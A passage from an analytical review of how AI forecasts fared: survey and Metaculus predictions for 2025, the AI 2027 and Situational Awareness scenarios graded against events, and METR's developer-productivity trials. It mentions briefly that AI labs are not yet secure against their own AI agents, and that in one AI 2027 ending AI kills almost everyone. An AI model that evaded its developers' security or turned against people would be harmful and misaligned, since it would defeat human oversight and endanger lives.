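| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| Combined run rate | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | +$14.4 billion |
| Public concern | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | −1.4 points |

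The group's forecasts were too high on two questions and too low on the other five, though the errors on FrontierMath and RE-Bench were tiny. The worst forecast by ratio was for public concern, at 3.2 times the outcome. The revenue forecast was about half the outcome.

**Revenue.** The organisers gave respondents a baseline of $4.7 billion, which included OpenAI's run rate from August 2024. By December that run rate was much higher, and Epoch AI puts the combined run rate at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the baseline. Applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, which is still more than $8 billion too low. The outdated baseline therefore explains around 40% of the miss. The rest came from growth that hardly anyone expected, as revenue rose 4.8-fold in a year.

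Some respondents may also have forecast total revenue for 2025 instead of the run rate in December. Of the 33 who explained their answers, nine clearly meant run rate, two clearly meant the full year, and the other 22 were vague. Cotra says on Planned Obsolescence that she misread the question this way. Her forecast of about $17 billion was very close to the companies' total revenue for the year, but she thinks that was a coincidence because she had probably multiplied the baseline by a growth rate.

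**Cybench.** The starting figure was again too low. The organisers told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, and adding that gain to 45% would have halved the error. Many respondents also thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking benchmark because such scores would attract scrutiny. But Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks (82%) that the company had set up.

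**SWE-bench Verified.** This is the one benchmark where the group was too aggressive, and the baseline may again be part of the reason. OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024, while the survey was open, and reported a score of 71.7%. Some respondents used that score as their starting point. Binksmith and colleagues later explained that it didn't count because o3 had five attempts at each problem, and that the best valid score that month was 62%. The real gain over the year was therefore about 19 points, more than the 16 expected by someone who started from 71.7% and forecast 88%.

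A forecast of 88% was also near the practical ceiling, so the actual score could not have been much higher. Epoch AI found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the many models it had run. AI Futures Project acknowledges that the *AI 2027* scenario overshot on the same benchmark.

**FrontierMath.** The overall median forecast of 40% was nearly perfect, partly by luck. People who answered before OpenAI announced o3 were about 30 points too low, and those who answered afterwards were about 10 points too high. The later group's overestimate is partly understandable, since o3 had just raised the best reported score from 2% to about 24%. But that figure came from OpenAI's own testing, and Epoch AI's best later result for o3 was 18.7%.

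OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the starting and final scores aren't strictly comparable. Epoch AI first recorded an outcome of 66.3% and then revised it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error. The RE-Bench result comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and no one had tested the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The true best score may well have been higher, which would make the forecast too cautious.

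**Public concern.** Some respondents expected job losses and safety worries to push AI up the list of national problems. Concern rose by roughly half, but from almost nothing. The forecast implied that 20 of every 1,000 people polled would name technology, but only about six did. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents picked a small round number. Still, people who work on a technology often overestimate how much everyone else thinks about it.

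The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity and 65% for the models' ability to act autonomously, and both levels rose. The level for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons also rose, though respondents had given that only a 30% chance. The question on persuasion has no answer because OpenAI dropped that category when it rewrote the whole framework in April 2025. In May the organisers expected the rewrite to leave the weapons question unresolved as well, but they later ruled it a yes.

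Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. These ranges contained the outcome 70% to 87% of the time on the benchmarks, 73% on public concern and only 58% on revenue. The average over the seven questions was 77%, so the forecasters were not very overconfident overall, though they were more so on revenue.

### Why short and long timelines scored alike

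Epoch AI compared respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. On the benchmark questions, where higher scores are better, the short-timeline group averaged −0.014 and the long-timeline group +0.059. That gap is tiny relative to the range of individual scores, which ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally good at forecasting, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance about two times in five (p = 0.39).

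The short-timeline group forecast higher benchmark scores. That probably made them less accurate on SWE-bench Verified, but it should have helped on Cybench and OSWorld, where the median forecast was too low. Because the errors went in both directions, forecasting slightly higher scores than everyone else made little difference overall.

People often disagree about timelines because they disagree about what benchmark scores mean, so two people could forecast the same SWE-bench score for December and still differ by twenty years on when AGI will arrive. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, had a median date for AGI of around 2031 at the time, while Ege Erdil, who co-founded the start-up Mechanize, has argued that it is decades away. Epoch AI thinks a crucial difference between them is how far each treats benchmarks as a guide to real progress.

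Accuracy on the benchmarks doesn't favor a 2030 date for human-level AI over later ones, because respondents with later dates were about as accurate. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that 2030 was the respondents' median date and that they were about right on benchmarks, which would "naively" suggest that the world is on track for 2030.

The people near the top of the rankings also tended to overpredict benchmarks. Cotra, who came third, judged herself "somewhat too bullish" on benchmark scores and "much too bearish" on revenue. She notes that this is the reverse of the usual story, in which people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be. Among the AI Futures Project's staff, Jonas Vollmer (10th) made his worst forecast on SWE-bench Verified, while Thomas Larsen (16th) and Daniel Kokotajlo (41st) made theirs on RE-Bench. All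 three had expected more progress on those benchmarks than there was.

### Crowd forecasts that came out too high

The largest dated miss by a public forecasting site was Metaculus' forecast of when OpenAI would announce GPT-5. When *When will GPT5 be announced?* (2023) closed on the last day of 2023, the median was 25 August 2024. OpenAI announced GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, more than eleven months later. Forecasters had given a 25% chance to dates after 10 February 2025, so the outcome was unlikely by their own estimate but not a shock. They gave their dates on the assumption that a deepfake attempt had, or had not, made major news in 2023. That condition has almost nothing to do with OpenAI's schedule, so the median is a fair guide to what people expected.

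On Metaculus' *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023), an unconditional question about the date, the median forecast in the winter of 2024–25 was 5 July 2025. The last median before the announcement was 14 August, a week after the true date, but OpenAI had been advertising the launch for weeks by then. The crowd on Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025) correctly reached 99.9%. An accurate forecast just before an event is weak evidence of whether people predicted it a year earlier.

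The other misses concern benchmarks. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) and *What will be the best normalized score achieved* (2025), on RE-Bench, repeat questions from the AI Digest survey with a different group of forecasters. Metaculus' *What will be the best score by an AI* (2025) covers Humanity's Last Exam. The FrontierMath and RE-Bench outcomes in the table come from AI Digest. For Humanity's Last Exam, Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) gives a top score of 38.3% in early February 2026, a month after the deadline. That is about one percentage point above the figure in the yearly review of 2025 predictions.

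| Question | Date of forecast | Crowd's forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement of GPT-5 | By end of 2023 | 25 August 2024 | 7 August 2025 | 11 months late |
| Best FrontierMath score in 2025 | 22 February 2025 | 65.7% | 40.7% | −25 points |
| Best RE-Bench score in 2025 | 17 February 2025 | 1.45 | 1.13 | −0.32 |
| Best Humanity's Last Exam score in 2025 | Between March and July 2025 | 64.6% | About 38% | −26 points |
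| Same question | 14 July 2025 | 55.4% | About 38% | −17 points |
| Same question | 28 October 2025 | 50.1% | About 38% | −12 points |

The forecasts for Humanity's Last Exam fell steadily but were still 12 points too high with two months to go. The best score quadrupled in a year, from about 9% at the start of 2025, but the crowd had expected even more. The FrontierMath forecasts were probably too high because of o3. People had just watched that one model gain more than 20 points, and they seem to have expected more jumps like it. Epoch AI's analyst also forecast too high and thinks he updated too much on o3.

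On Manifold, another site, people bet (mostly with play money) and the price gives a probability. The price on *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* implied a 59% chance of a score of 50% or more. *What will be the best normalized score achieved* implied a 59% chance of at least 1.2 on RE-Bench. In May 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam score in 2025?* implied a 55% chance of a score above 50%. None of the three happened. If they had been independent, the chance of that would have been about 8%, but they weren't, since the same models set the scores on all three.

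These markets deserve less weight than the survey. The FrontierMath market had 14 traders and the RE-Bench market had six. Both appear to have been settled in February 2025 at the odds at the time, long before anyone knew the result, so traders had little reason to forecast the December outcome accurately. The Metaculus crowds were also small, with 15 forecasters on FrontierMath and 10 on RE-Bench. The GPT-5 date forecast is better evidence because its question has resolved and the forecast fits what Microsoft reportedly expected at the time.

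Many other forecasts were too low. In February 2025, other copies of the survey's questions on Metaculus had estimates of 62.3% for Cybench, 52.3% for OSWorld, 77.3% for SWE-bench Verified and $19.7 billion for revenue. Results exceeded all four, by about 20 points for Cybench and OSWorld, though only three or four people had answered each question. Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* did better, with a 62% chance of a score of 75% or more.

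Forecasters were sometimes right even when AI missed a milestone. Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* drew 293 forecasters and resolved No. On 1 November 2025 they gave it only a 14% chance, so they had mostly expected that answer.

Forecasters on Metaculus made the opposite error with GPT-6, expecting it later than it came. At the start of November 2025, the median release date among 16 forecasters was 9 March 2027, with only a 25% chance of a release before 26 September 2026. AFP reported that OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, six months before the median. Perhaps they expected another long wait because GPT-5 had taken so long.

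### Calibration across many questions

Three studies of Metaculus check many resolved AI questions together.

*An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, a 2021 review, found weak signs of overprediction. It used the forecast a quarter of the way through each question's life, because later forecasts often just reflect an answer that has become obvious. At that stage, the typical AI question had only 12 predictions, compared with 39 for other questions.

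Open Philanthropy (2023) examined 111 questions it commissioned in 2019 on AI benchmarks, computing power, research publications and economic indicators, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of them had a clear answer. The average logarithmic score, which is higher when a forecaster puts more probability near the true value, was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the forecasting site. AI was therefore harder to forecast than most subjects, though about 70% of the forecasts still beat chance. It also found that the direction of the errors depended on the topic. The benchmark questions differed significantly in "optimism" from those on computing power and publications, so an average over all AI questions would hide errors that partly cancel out.

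In its own analysis, Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.207 for yes-or-no questions about AI. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. Metaculus argues that 0.207 is clearly better than a coin flip and that its numeric forecasts were better still.

The crowd did better than a coin flip, but that is a weak test. If 30% of the questions resolved Yes, someone who knew only that and answered 30% every time would score 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, almost the same as the crowd. A Brier score also doesn't show whether the forecasts were too high or too low. None of the three studies covers the questions about 2025, so there is no equivalent check on whether the table's misses on those questions are typical.

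### A median that moves later

Metaculus also has a long-running question on when the first "weakly general AI" will appear, meaning a single system that can pass a fixed set of tests. In August 2025 the median forecast was April 2027. By July 2026 it was August 2028, with about 1,800 forecasters. The median moved 16 months later in 11 months, so the forecasters seem to have concluded that they had been too aggressive.

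The older forecast can't be counted as a miss yet, because April 2027 has not arrived, and a system that passed the tests before then would make the forecast too cautious. Even if the date passes without such a system, April 2027 was only the median, so the crowd had put half its probability on later dates. The crowd's membership also changes from year to year.

A median of this kind also tends to move later when nothing happens. In August 2025, the median wait was 20 months. If forecasters think the event has the same chance of happening each month until it does, and 11 months pass without it or any other news, the median wait is still 20 months, so the median date moves 11 months later, to March 2028. On that assumption, only five of the 16 months reflect a more pessimistic view of AI. Real forecasters probably expect the chance to rise as systems improve, in which case waiting alone would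 move the date by less, and more of the shift would reflect a change of mind.

For such a question, it is better to fix the date and track the probability. In August 2025 the crowd gave a 50% chance of weakly general AI by April 2027. Under the same simple model, the crowd's July 2026 median implies a chance of about 22%. That is a substantial drop, but if the crowd is well calibrated, events given that chance should still happen about one time in five.

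## Detailed scenarios graded against events

A scenario is a story about the future with dates and numbers. People can compare its early chapters with events long before its climax is due, whereas nobody can grade a median date for AGI until that date arrives. The best-known recent scenario is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote it, checks a scenario in four steps:

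1. Write a concrete, dated account of how AI will develop.
2. Wait.
3. Compare the account with events. If they are following roughly the same course, estimate how fast they are moving relative to the account.
4. Speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast to match.

The third step divides actual progress by the progress the scenario predicted for the same period to get the pace multiplier. A multiplier of 0.5 means events are moving at half the predicted speed. The method assumes that events follow the scenario's path and differ only in speed. If they take a different path, for example because governments halt the leading companies, the multiplier means very little.

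### What *AI 2027* forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company. By early 2026 its AI systems make software research about 1.5 times as fast as it would be with people alone. In early 2027 they come close to doing all the programming, and China steals the leading model. Within about a year, the AI improves itself until it far exceeds the best humans at every cognitive task. In one ending, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and keeps its AI aligned with human interests.

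The title *AI 2027* made the team sound more confident than it was. At the launch, Kokotajlo and Lifland described the team as "highly uncertain". In Filan's August 2026 podcast interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, but that the median had moved later by publication. The team still saw 2027 as close to the single most likely year. The median can fall later than the most likely year, because someone can give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI is less likely than not to come by 2030. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticizes the Guardian and other newspapers for comparing the old most likely year with a new median, which exaggerated how far the forecast had moved.

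### The February 2026 grading

In February 2026 the team graded the scenario against events up to the end of 2025 and concluded that, overall, progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted.

| Measure | In the scenario | What happened | Pace multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Well below 1 |
| OpenAI's run rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion | About 1.16 |
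| Valuation of the leading company | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 0.44 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Two different curves | Fast growth | 0.66 or 1.04 |
| Uplift in AI software research | Rising from early 2025 | About the level assumed for early 2025 | 0.17 |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on schedule | Near 1 |

The valuation multiplier is the easiest to work out by hand. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in early April 2025. The leading company in the scenario reaches $500 billion in June, and OpenAI got there in October. OpenAI therefore took six months to reach a valuation that the scenario's company reached in two to three. The multiplier is 2.4 ÷ 6 = 0.40 if "June" means the middle of the month and 2.9 ÷ 6 = 0.48 if it means the end. The team's own score of 0.44 lies between them.

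The multipliers for revenue and valuation averaged 0.80, which implies a revenue multiplier of about 1.16. The best model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose 2.5 points from 72%, while the scenario called for a gain of 13 points.

The total depends on the averaging method. The team averaged within categories first and then across them, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them concern computing power, where the forecasts did well, and those seven count for less when averaged by category. The category average seems better for judging progress in AI, since data centres are an input to it. Choosing it also made the team's own forecasts look less accurate.

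The time horizon forecast has two scores because the team had shared a faulty graph. Its curve rose faster than a typical run of the team's own forecasting model in which AI becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027. METR's measurements grew at 0.66 times the pace of the faulty curve and 1.04 times the pace of the correct curve from the model. The model was therefore about right on this measure, but the public graph was too aggressive. The team deserves credit for the model but also some blame for the graph, because most readers never looked at the model.

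### The dispute over uplift

The lowest score, 0.17, is for uplift in AI software research. The team later lowered the estimate of early 2025 uplift it had when it wrote *AI 2027*, partly because a randomized trial by METR found that AI tools slowed experienced developers down. By the end of 2025, the team's estimate of uplift had risen only to about the scenario's starting level.

On his blog Second Thoughts, Steve Newman argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast, and that the headline figure of 65% mostly reflected things such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that uplift had risen about as fast as they expected but from a lower starting point, so the 17% figure made the miss look worse than it was. They also pointed out that uplift, unlike revenue, can't be observed directly and is an educated guess.

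Their reply is fair about speed, but a lower starting point still delays everything that depends on uplift. A simple model that the team published in August 2026 gives a way to estimate the delay. It forecasts the arrival of the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The model assumes that U − 1, where U is the uplift in coding, doubles at a steady rate until U reaches the level of an automated coder. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. U − 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

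The current uplift is very uncertain, though. The survey of Anthropic's staff put it at about 4, which would bring the date forward to around September 2027. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a later METR study, as roughly a lower bound, which would push the date back to around April 2030. Newman therefore seems right to emphasize uplift, since measuring it better could move the forecast by more than two years, while the SWE-bench score could hardly change it.

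### The August 2026 regrading

In August the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used about 75% as his working figure. Some of the rise reflected real growth, since revenue had exceeded the scenario's level and Lifland thought in the spring that valuations had caught up with the scenario.

But the list of predictions had also changed. The team dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions and its late-2025 predictions about computing power, set aside the forecast for the leading Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data, and scored the uplift from public and internal models separately. Dropping the benchmarks removed a very low score, but dropping the computing power predictions probably removed some good ones, so the net effect on the total is unclear. The 65% and 75% figures therefore can't be treated as two points on one trend.

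The scenario's biggest miss was on public attention. It has AI becoming a much more prominent concern, but the survey the team had chosen showed no progress toward that. The team thinks AI seems more salient than a year earlier and wonders whether it chose the wrong measure. It may have, but respondents to the AI Digest survey also overestimated public concern. The miss matters less for timelines than for politics, since public attention doesn't make models improve faster.

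The other clear miss was on China. In the scenario's mid-2026 chapter, the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects and prioritizes getting them more computing power, which the team concluded had not happened. The team also doubts that OpenAI and Anthropic have reached the security level the scenario gave OpenBrain, which is meant to withstand criminal hackers and disgruntled employees, because the two companies are not yet secure against their own AI agents. The scenario was close on the gap between the best American and Chinese models, which it put at about six months and the team put at about seven.

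Several of the scenario's forecasts are due this month:

- **Revenue.** The leading company has a run rate of $55 billion. Reuters, citing a source, reported in August that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July, so this forecast was too cautious.
- **Valuation.** Lifland gives the scenario's figure for December as $3 trillion. Reuters reported in late September, citing Bloomberg, that OpenAI was seeking money at about $1.4 trillion. This one looks about twice too high.
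- **Time horizon.** A central run of the original model has AI completing coding tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, at an 80% success rate. METR's lower estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, at the easier 50% rate, was less than a tenth of that. The forecast is probably too aggressive, though that estimate was a shaky one.

These results can't establish whether the dramatic part of the scenario is right. A reader of Newman's post objected that *AI 2027* tells two stories, one of fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and one of a sudden leap, and that the first doesn't imply the second. Newman thinks that people who expect an explosion and people who expect something slower make much the same predictions until very capable AI arrives. Lifland disagrees and expects useful evidence before then, though he worries that it will be easy to ignore. In February the team guessed that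 even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

### Authors grading themselves

People who grade their own forecasts have a reason to be lenient. The numerical grading doesn't look lenient, given the choice of average and the 17% score for uplift, but the team's verdict that most of its qualitative predictions were on pace is easier to dispute. One reader of the February grading pointed out that companies now release their best coding models within about a month of having them, while the scenario suggested they would keep them private for much longer. Kokotajlo agreed and said he had forgotten to mention it. Another reader objected to the "on track" grade for AI's ability to help with biological weapons. Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out that its model needed stronger safeguards, a more cautious statement than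 the grade implied.

Some outsiders have graded the scenario more generously than its own team did, and others more harshly. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) judged the SWE-bench forecast only about a month late because Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% at the end of September 2025. That was too generous, since the forecast was 85%. One reader of the February grading put the overall pace at 75% to 80%, and another posted a chatbot's estimate of 70%. *AI 2027 Tracker*, which independently follows 53 of the scenario's predictions, found that the risks were arriving ahead of the capabilities. Newman was the harshest outside critic, and he corrected his post after the exchange about uplift.

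None of these assessments is thorough enough to replace the team's own, but they make it unlikely that the 65% figure was much too high. Most of the disagreement is about which predictions matter.

### The authors' own dates

The team also changed its expectations in response to events. In the table, AGI means AI that at least matches the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
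|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In the nine months after publication, Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. Lifland's reasons included the METR trial and corrections to the forecasting model. Kokotajlo said in November 2025 that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. Like the Metaculus crowd, both men had in effect judged their earlier dates too aggressive.

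AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed direction, moving Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had kept up the fast growth in METR's time horizons, and Claude Code's run rate had passed $2.5 billion in early February. Both also shortened their estimates of the time horizons' doubling time from five and a half months, Kokotajlo to four and Lifland to four and a half.

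Part of Kokotajlo's shift was based on judgement rather than measurement. He had thought an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but he lowered that to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. The difference is about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, this change alone brings his date forward by around six months.

By April, both men's AGI dates fell between the ones they gave at publication and the ones they gave in January. The August update moved the dates slightly earlier again, but it also made them conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasts are now harder to grade, because a missed date will no longer count against them if a government or company slows development.

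### *Situational Awareness*

*Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, has less month-by-month detail than *AI 2027* but makes several dated forecasts. Its central claim was that AGI by 2027, meaning models that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, was "strikingly plausible".

He did best on **capital spending**. He expected companies to race towards trillion-dollar clusters of chips, and investment has exceeded his projections. He estimated that computing power and better algorithms would each contribute about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold each and tenfold together. Public data to June 2025 roughly matched that pace, though individual models were as much as a factor of three above or below the trend.

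Aschenbrenner was also right that the electricity would come from natural gas. Dubach notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Meta ordered ten gas plants for a planned 7.5-gigawatt data centre in Louisiana, and that companies had more than 250 gigawatts of new American gas capacity in development. But much of this is still only planned. A site under construction in the United Arab Emirates should eventually reach 5 gigawatts, but its builders planned only 0.2 gigawatts for the third quarter of 2026.

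**Open models** are Aschenbrenner's clearest miss. He expected models that anyone can download to fall behind as the leading companies kept their methods secret. A scorecard posted in the comments on Jamie Harris's *How did Leopold do* (2026) marks this as wrong, because models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba were only three to six months behind the best. Defenders correctly reply that the very best models are still proprietary. But his case for guarding American secrets assumed a lasting advantage, and a lead of a few months is a much weaker basis for it.

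Aschenbrenner's **revenue** forecast looked badly wrong in March 2026. Harris noted that Aschenbrenner had predicted a run rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, and that the best figure so far was $60 billion. Harris softened his wording after a reader replied that this was within a factor of two with three months left. In August, The Business Times reported that OpenAI's run rate had passed $40 billion, which together with Anthropic's $65 billion makes more than $100 billion. The forecast was right to within weeks if it covered the industry, but too aggressive if it was for a single company, since neither had reached $100 billion.

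**AGI by 2027** is still open, with just over a year to go. The same scorecard rates general growth in capability as on track. That rating fits the benchmark results better than the results of the Berkeley test of professional assignments. Aschenbrenner's forecast that the American government would start a formal AGI project by 2027 or 2028 is also still open.

*Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Dubach, 2026) counts eight technology and infrastructure predictions that had come true by May 2026 and eight political economy predictions that had failed. Dubach argues that forecasting through a single vivid story with specific dates works for things that follow steady trends, such as computing power and investment, but fails for things that depend on political coalitions. *AI 2027* fits this pattern fairly well, since its forecasts of computing power held up but its chapter on the Chinese government did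 not. Revenue is harder to classify, because no steady trend led most forecasters to the figures AI companies reached in 2025.

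## Experiments that tested expected gains from AI

Uplift was the weakest part of *AI 2027*'s record, and the team could only estimate it. A randomized trial can measure it by comparing results with and without AI. Researchers assign AI to people or tasks at random, so differences in skill or difficulty tend to even out. In two recent trials, they also collected forecasts before anyone knew the outcome.

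### METR's trial of experienced developers

METR ran the better-known of these trials between February and June 2025. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report that 16 developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects. The developers had worked on those projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

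Each developer listed real jobs, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR also asked economists and machine-learning experts to forecast the result.

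The developers listed their jobs before the coin flip, so using AI could not change how the jobs were defined, though it can inflate counts of lines of code and pull requests.

| Forecasters | Forecast time saving | Measured saving | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 16 developers | 24% | −19% | −43 points |
| 34 economists | 39% | −19% | −58 points |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 38% | −19% | −57 points |

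The negative saving means tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the true slowdown may have been tiny, but all the forecasts are far outside that range. After the trial, the developers still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time.

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they could generally tell which tasks would take longer but misjudged how AI would affect them. METR paid the outside experts for accuracy but penalized large errors only lightly. The usual payment was $50 × (1 − error²), so an expert whose guess was off by 0.5 still earned $37.50.

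### Why the developers were slower

Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They also spent slightly more time doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code.

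The researchers considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, which probably led them to use it where it didn't help.
- They knew their projects so well that there was little for AI to add.
- The projects were large and complicated.
- The AI was unreliable.
- It lacked the unwritten knowledge that the developers had built up over years.

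The researchers found evidence against six other explanations, including outdated models, an unfamiliar editor and cheating. The evidence on the remaining ten was unclear. With only 16 developers, the trial couldn't separate these causes properly, and the researchers call this part of their analysis speculative. One of the unclear explanations is that some developers found working with AI less effortful. If people mistake less effort for less time, that would also explain why the developers still believed afterwards that AI had saved them time.

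The forecasters had some reason to expect a gain. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) cites a trial in which programmers finished a task 56% faster with GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, and field experiments in which output rose by 26%. Customer-support staff gained 14% to 15% on average, and the novices among them gained 34%. But the Copilot task was to write a basic web server, which is unlike most software work and probably close to many examples in the model's training data. These results are compatible with METR's if the gains from AI were largest on standard tasks and for people who knew little about the task.

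METR's result shows that people who used AI tools for hours every week could be wrong about whether the tools sped them up or slowed them down, though it doesn't show that AI slowed programmers in general in 2025.

### The 2026 follow-up

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) reports results separately for two groups. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (a speed-up of about 1.22 times) and 4% less time for the 47 new recruits (about 1.04 times). Neither result is statistically significant. The interval runs from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits.

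METR thinks both figures are probably too low because of who took part and what they submitted. More developers now refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and those are likely to be the people who gain most from it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some developers off. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

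In a hypothetical trial, AI saves 5% of the time on 60 of a developer's tasks and 50% on the other 40, and all the tasks take equally long by hand. The true average saving is 23%, but the trial measures 5% if the developer submits only the first 60 tasks. METR notes that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be affected, which limits the bias.

Some developers also didn't finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran several agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside re-analysis, deliberately favoured high values and estimated a 20% speed-up. But it could only reweight the tasks that developers had submitted, so the true figure could still be higher.

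The first trial may have had the same bias. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant says he held back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. But this doesn't explain the error in the developers' forecasts, because those forecasts were for the tasks they submitted.

The returning developers' saving of 18% is fairly close to the 24% the original group expected in early 2025. If the 18% saving is real, that forecast was less than a year too early.

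### Surveys of self-reported gains

People's estimates of their own gains are usually much larger than the gains the trials find. In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who said on average that Claude made them 50% more productive, up from 20% a year earlier. Merged pull requests per engineer per day had also risen by 67% when the company adopted Claude Code.

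Anthropic argued that METR's result doesn't carry over to its staff, because they avoid giving Claude the kinds of work that slowed METR's developers down. This is reasonable, but METR's developers could also choose not to use AI on any task where they thought it wouldn't help, and they were still slower. However, many of them were newer to the tools than Anthropic's staff.

In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about the speed and value of their work with AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question.

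The difference comes from people using AI to do things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. Suppose a researcher spends 10% of the week making a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and works at normal speed for the other 90%. Their speed-up is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times, even if the website is worth very little.

Even the value figures may be too high. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the questions. METR could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they learned from the 2025 trial or are overcorrecting for it. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have unusual views about AI.

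The median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025. METR's trial, which was running that month, found a slowdown. The trial involved different developers, so both results could be right, but its developers also wrongly believed they had gained roughly that much.

According to METR, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's research staff reported in the spring of 2026 came from a Slack poll. In the system card for its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic took the figure seriously but estimated that the overall pace of progress had less than doubled, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Anthropic also investigated early claims that the model had made major research contributions on its own, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than first thought.

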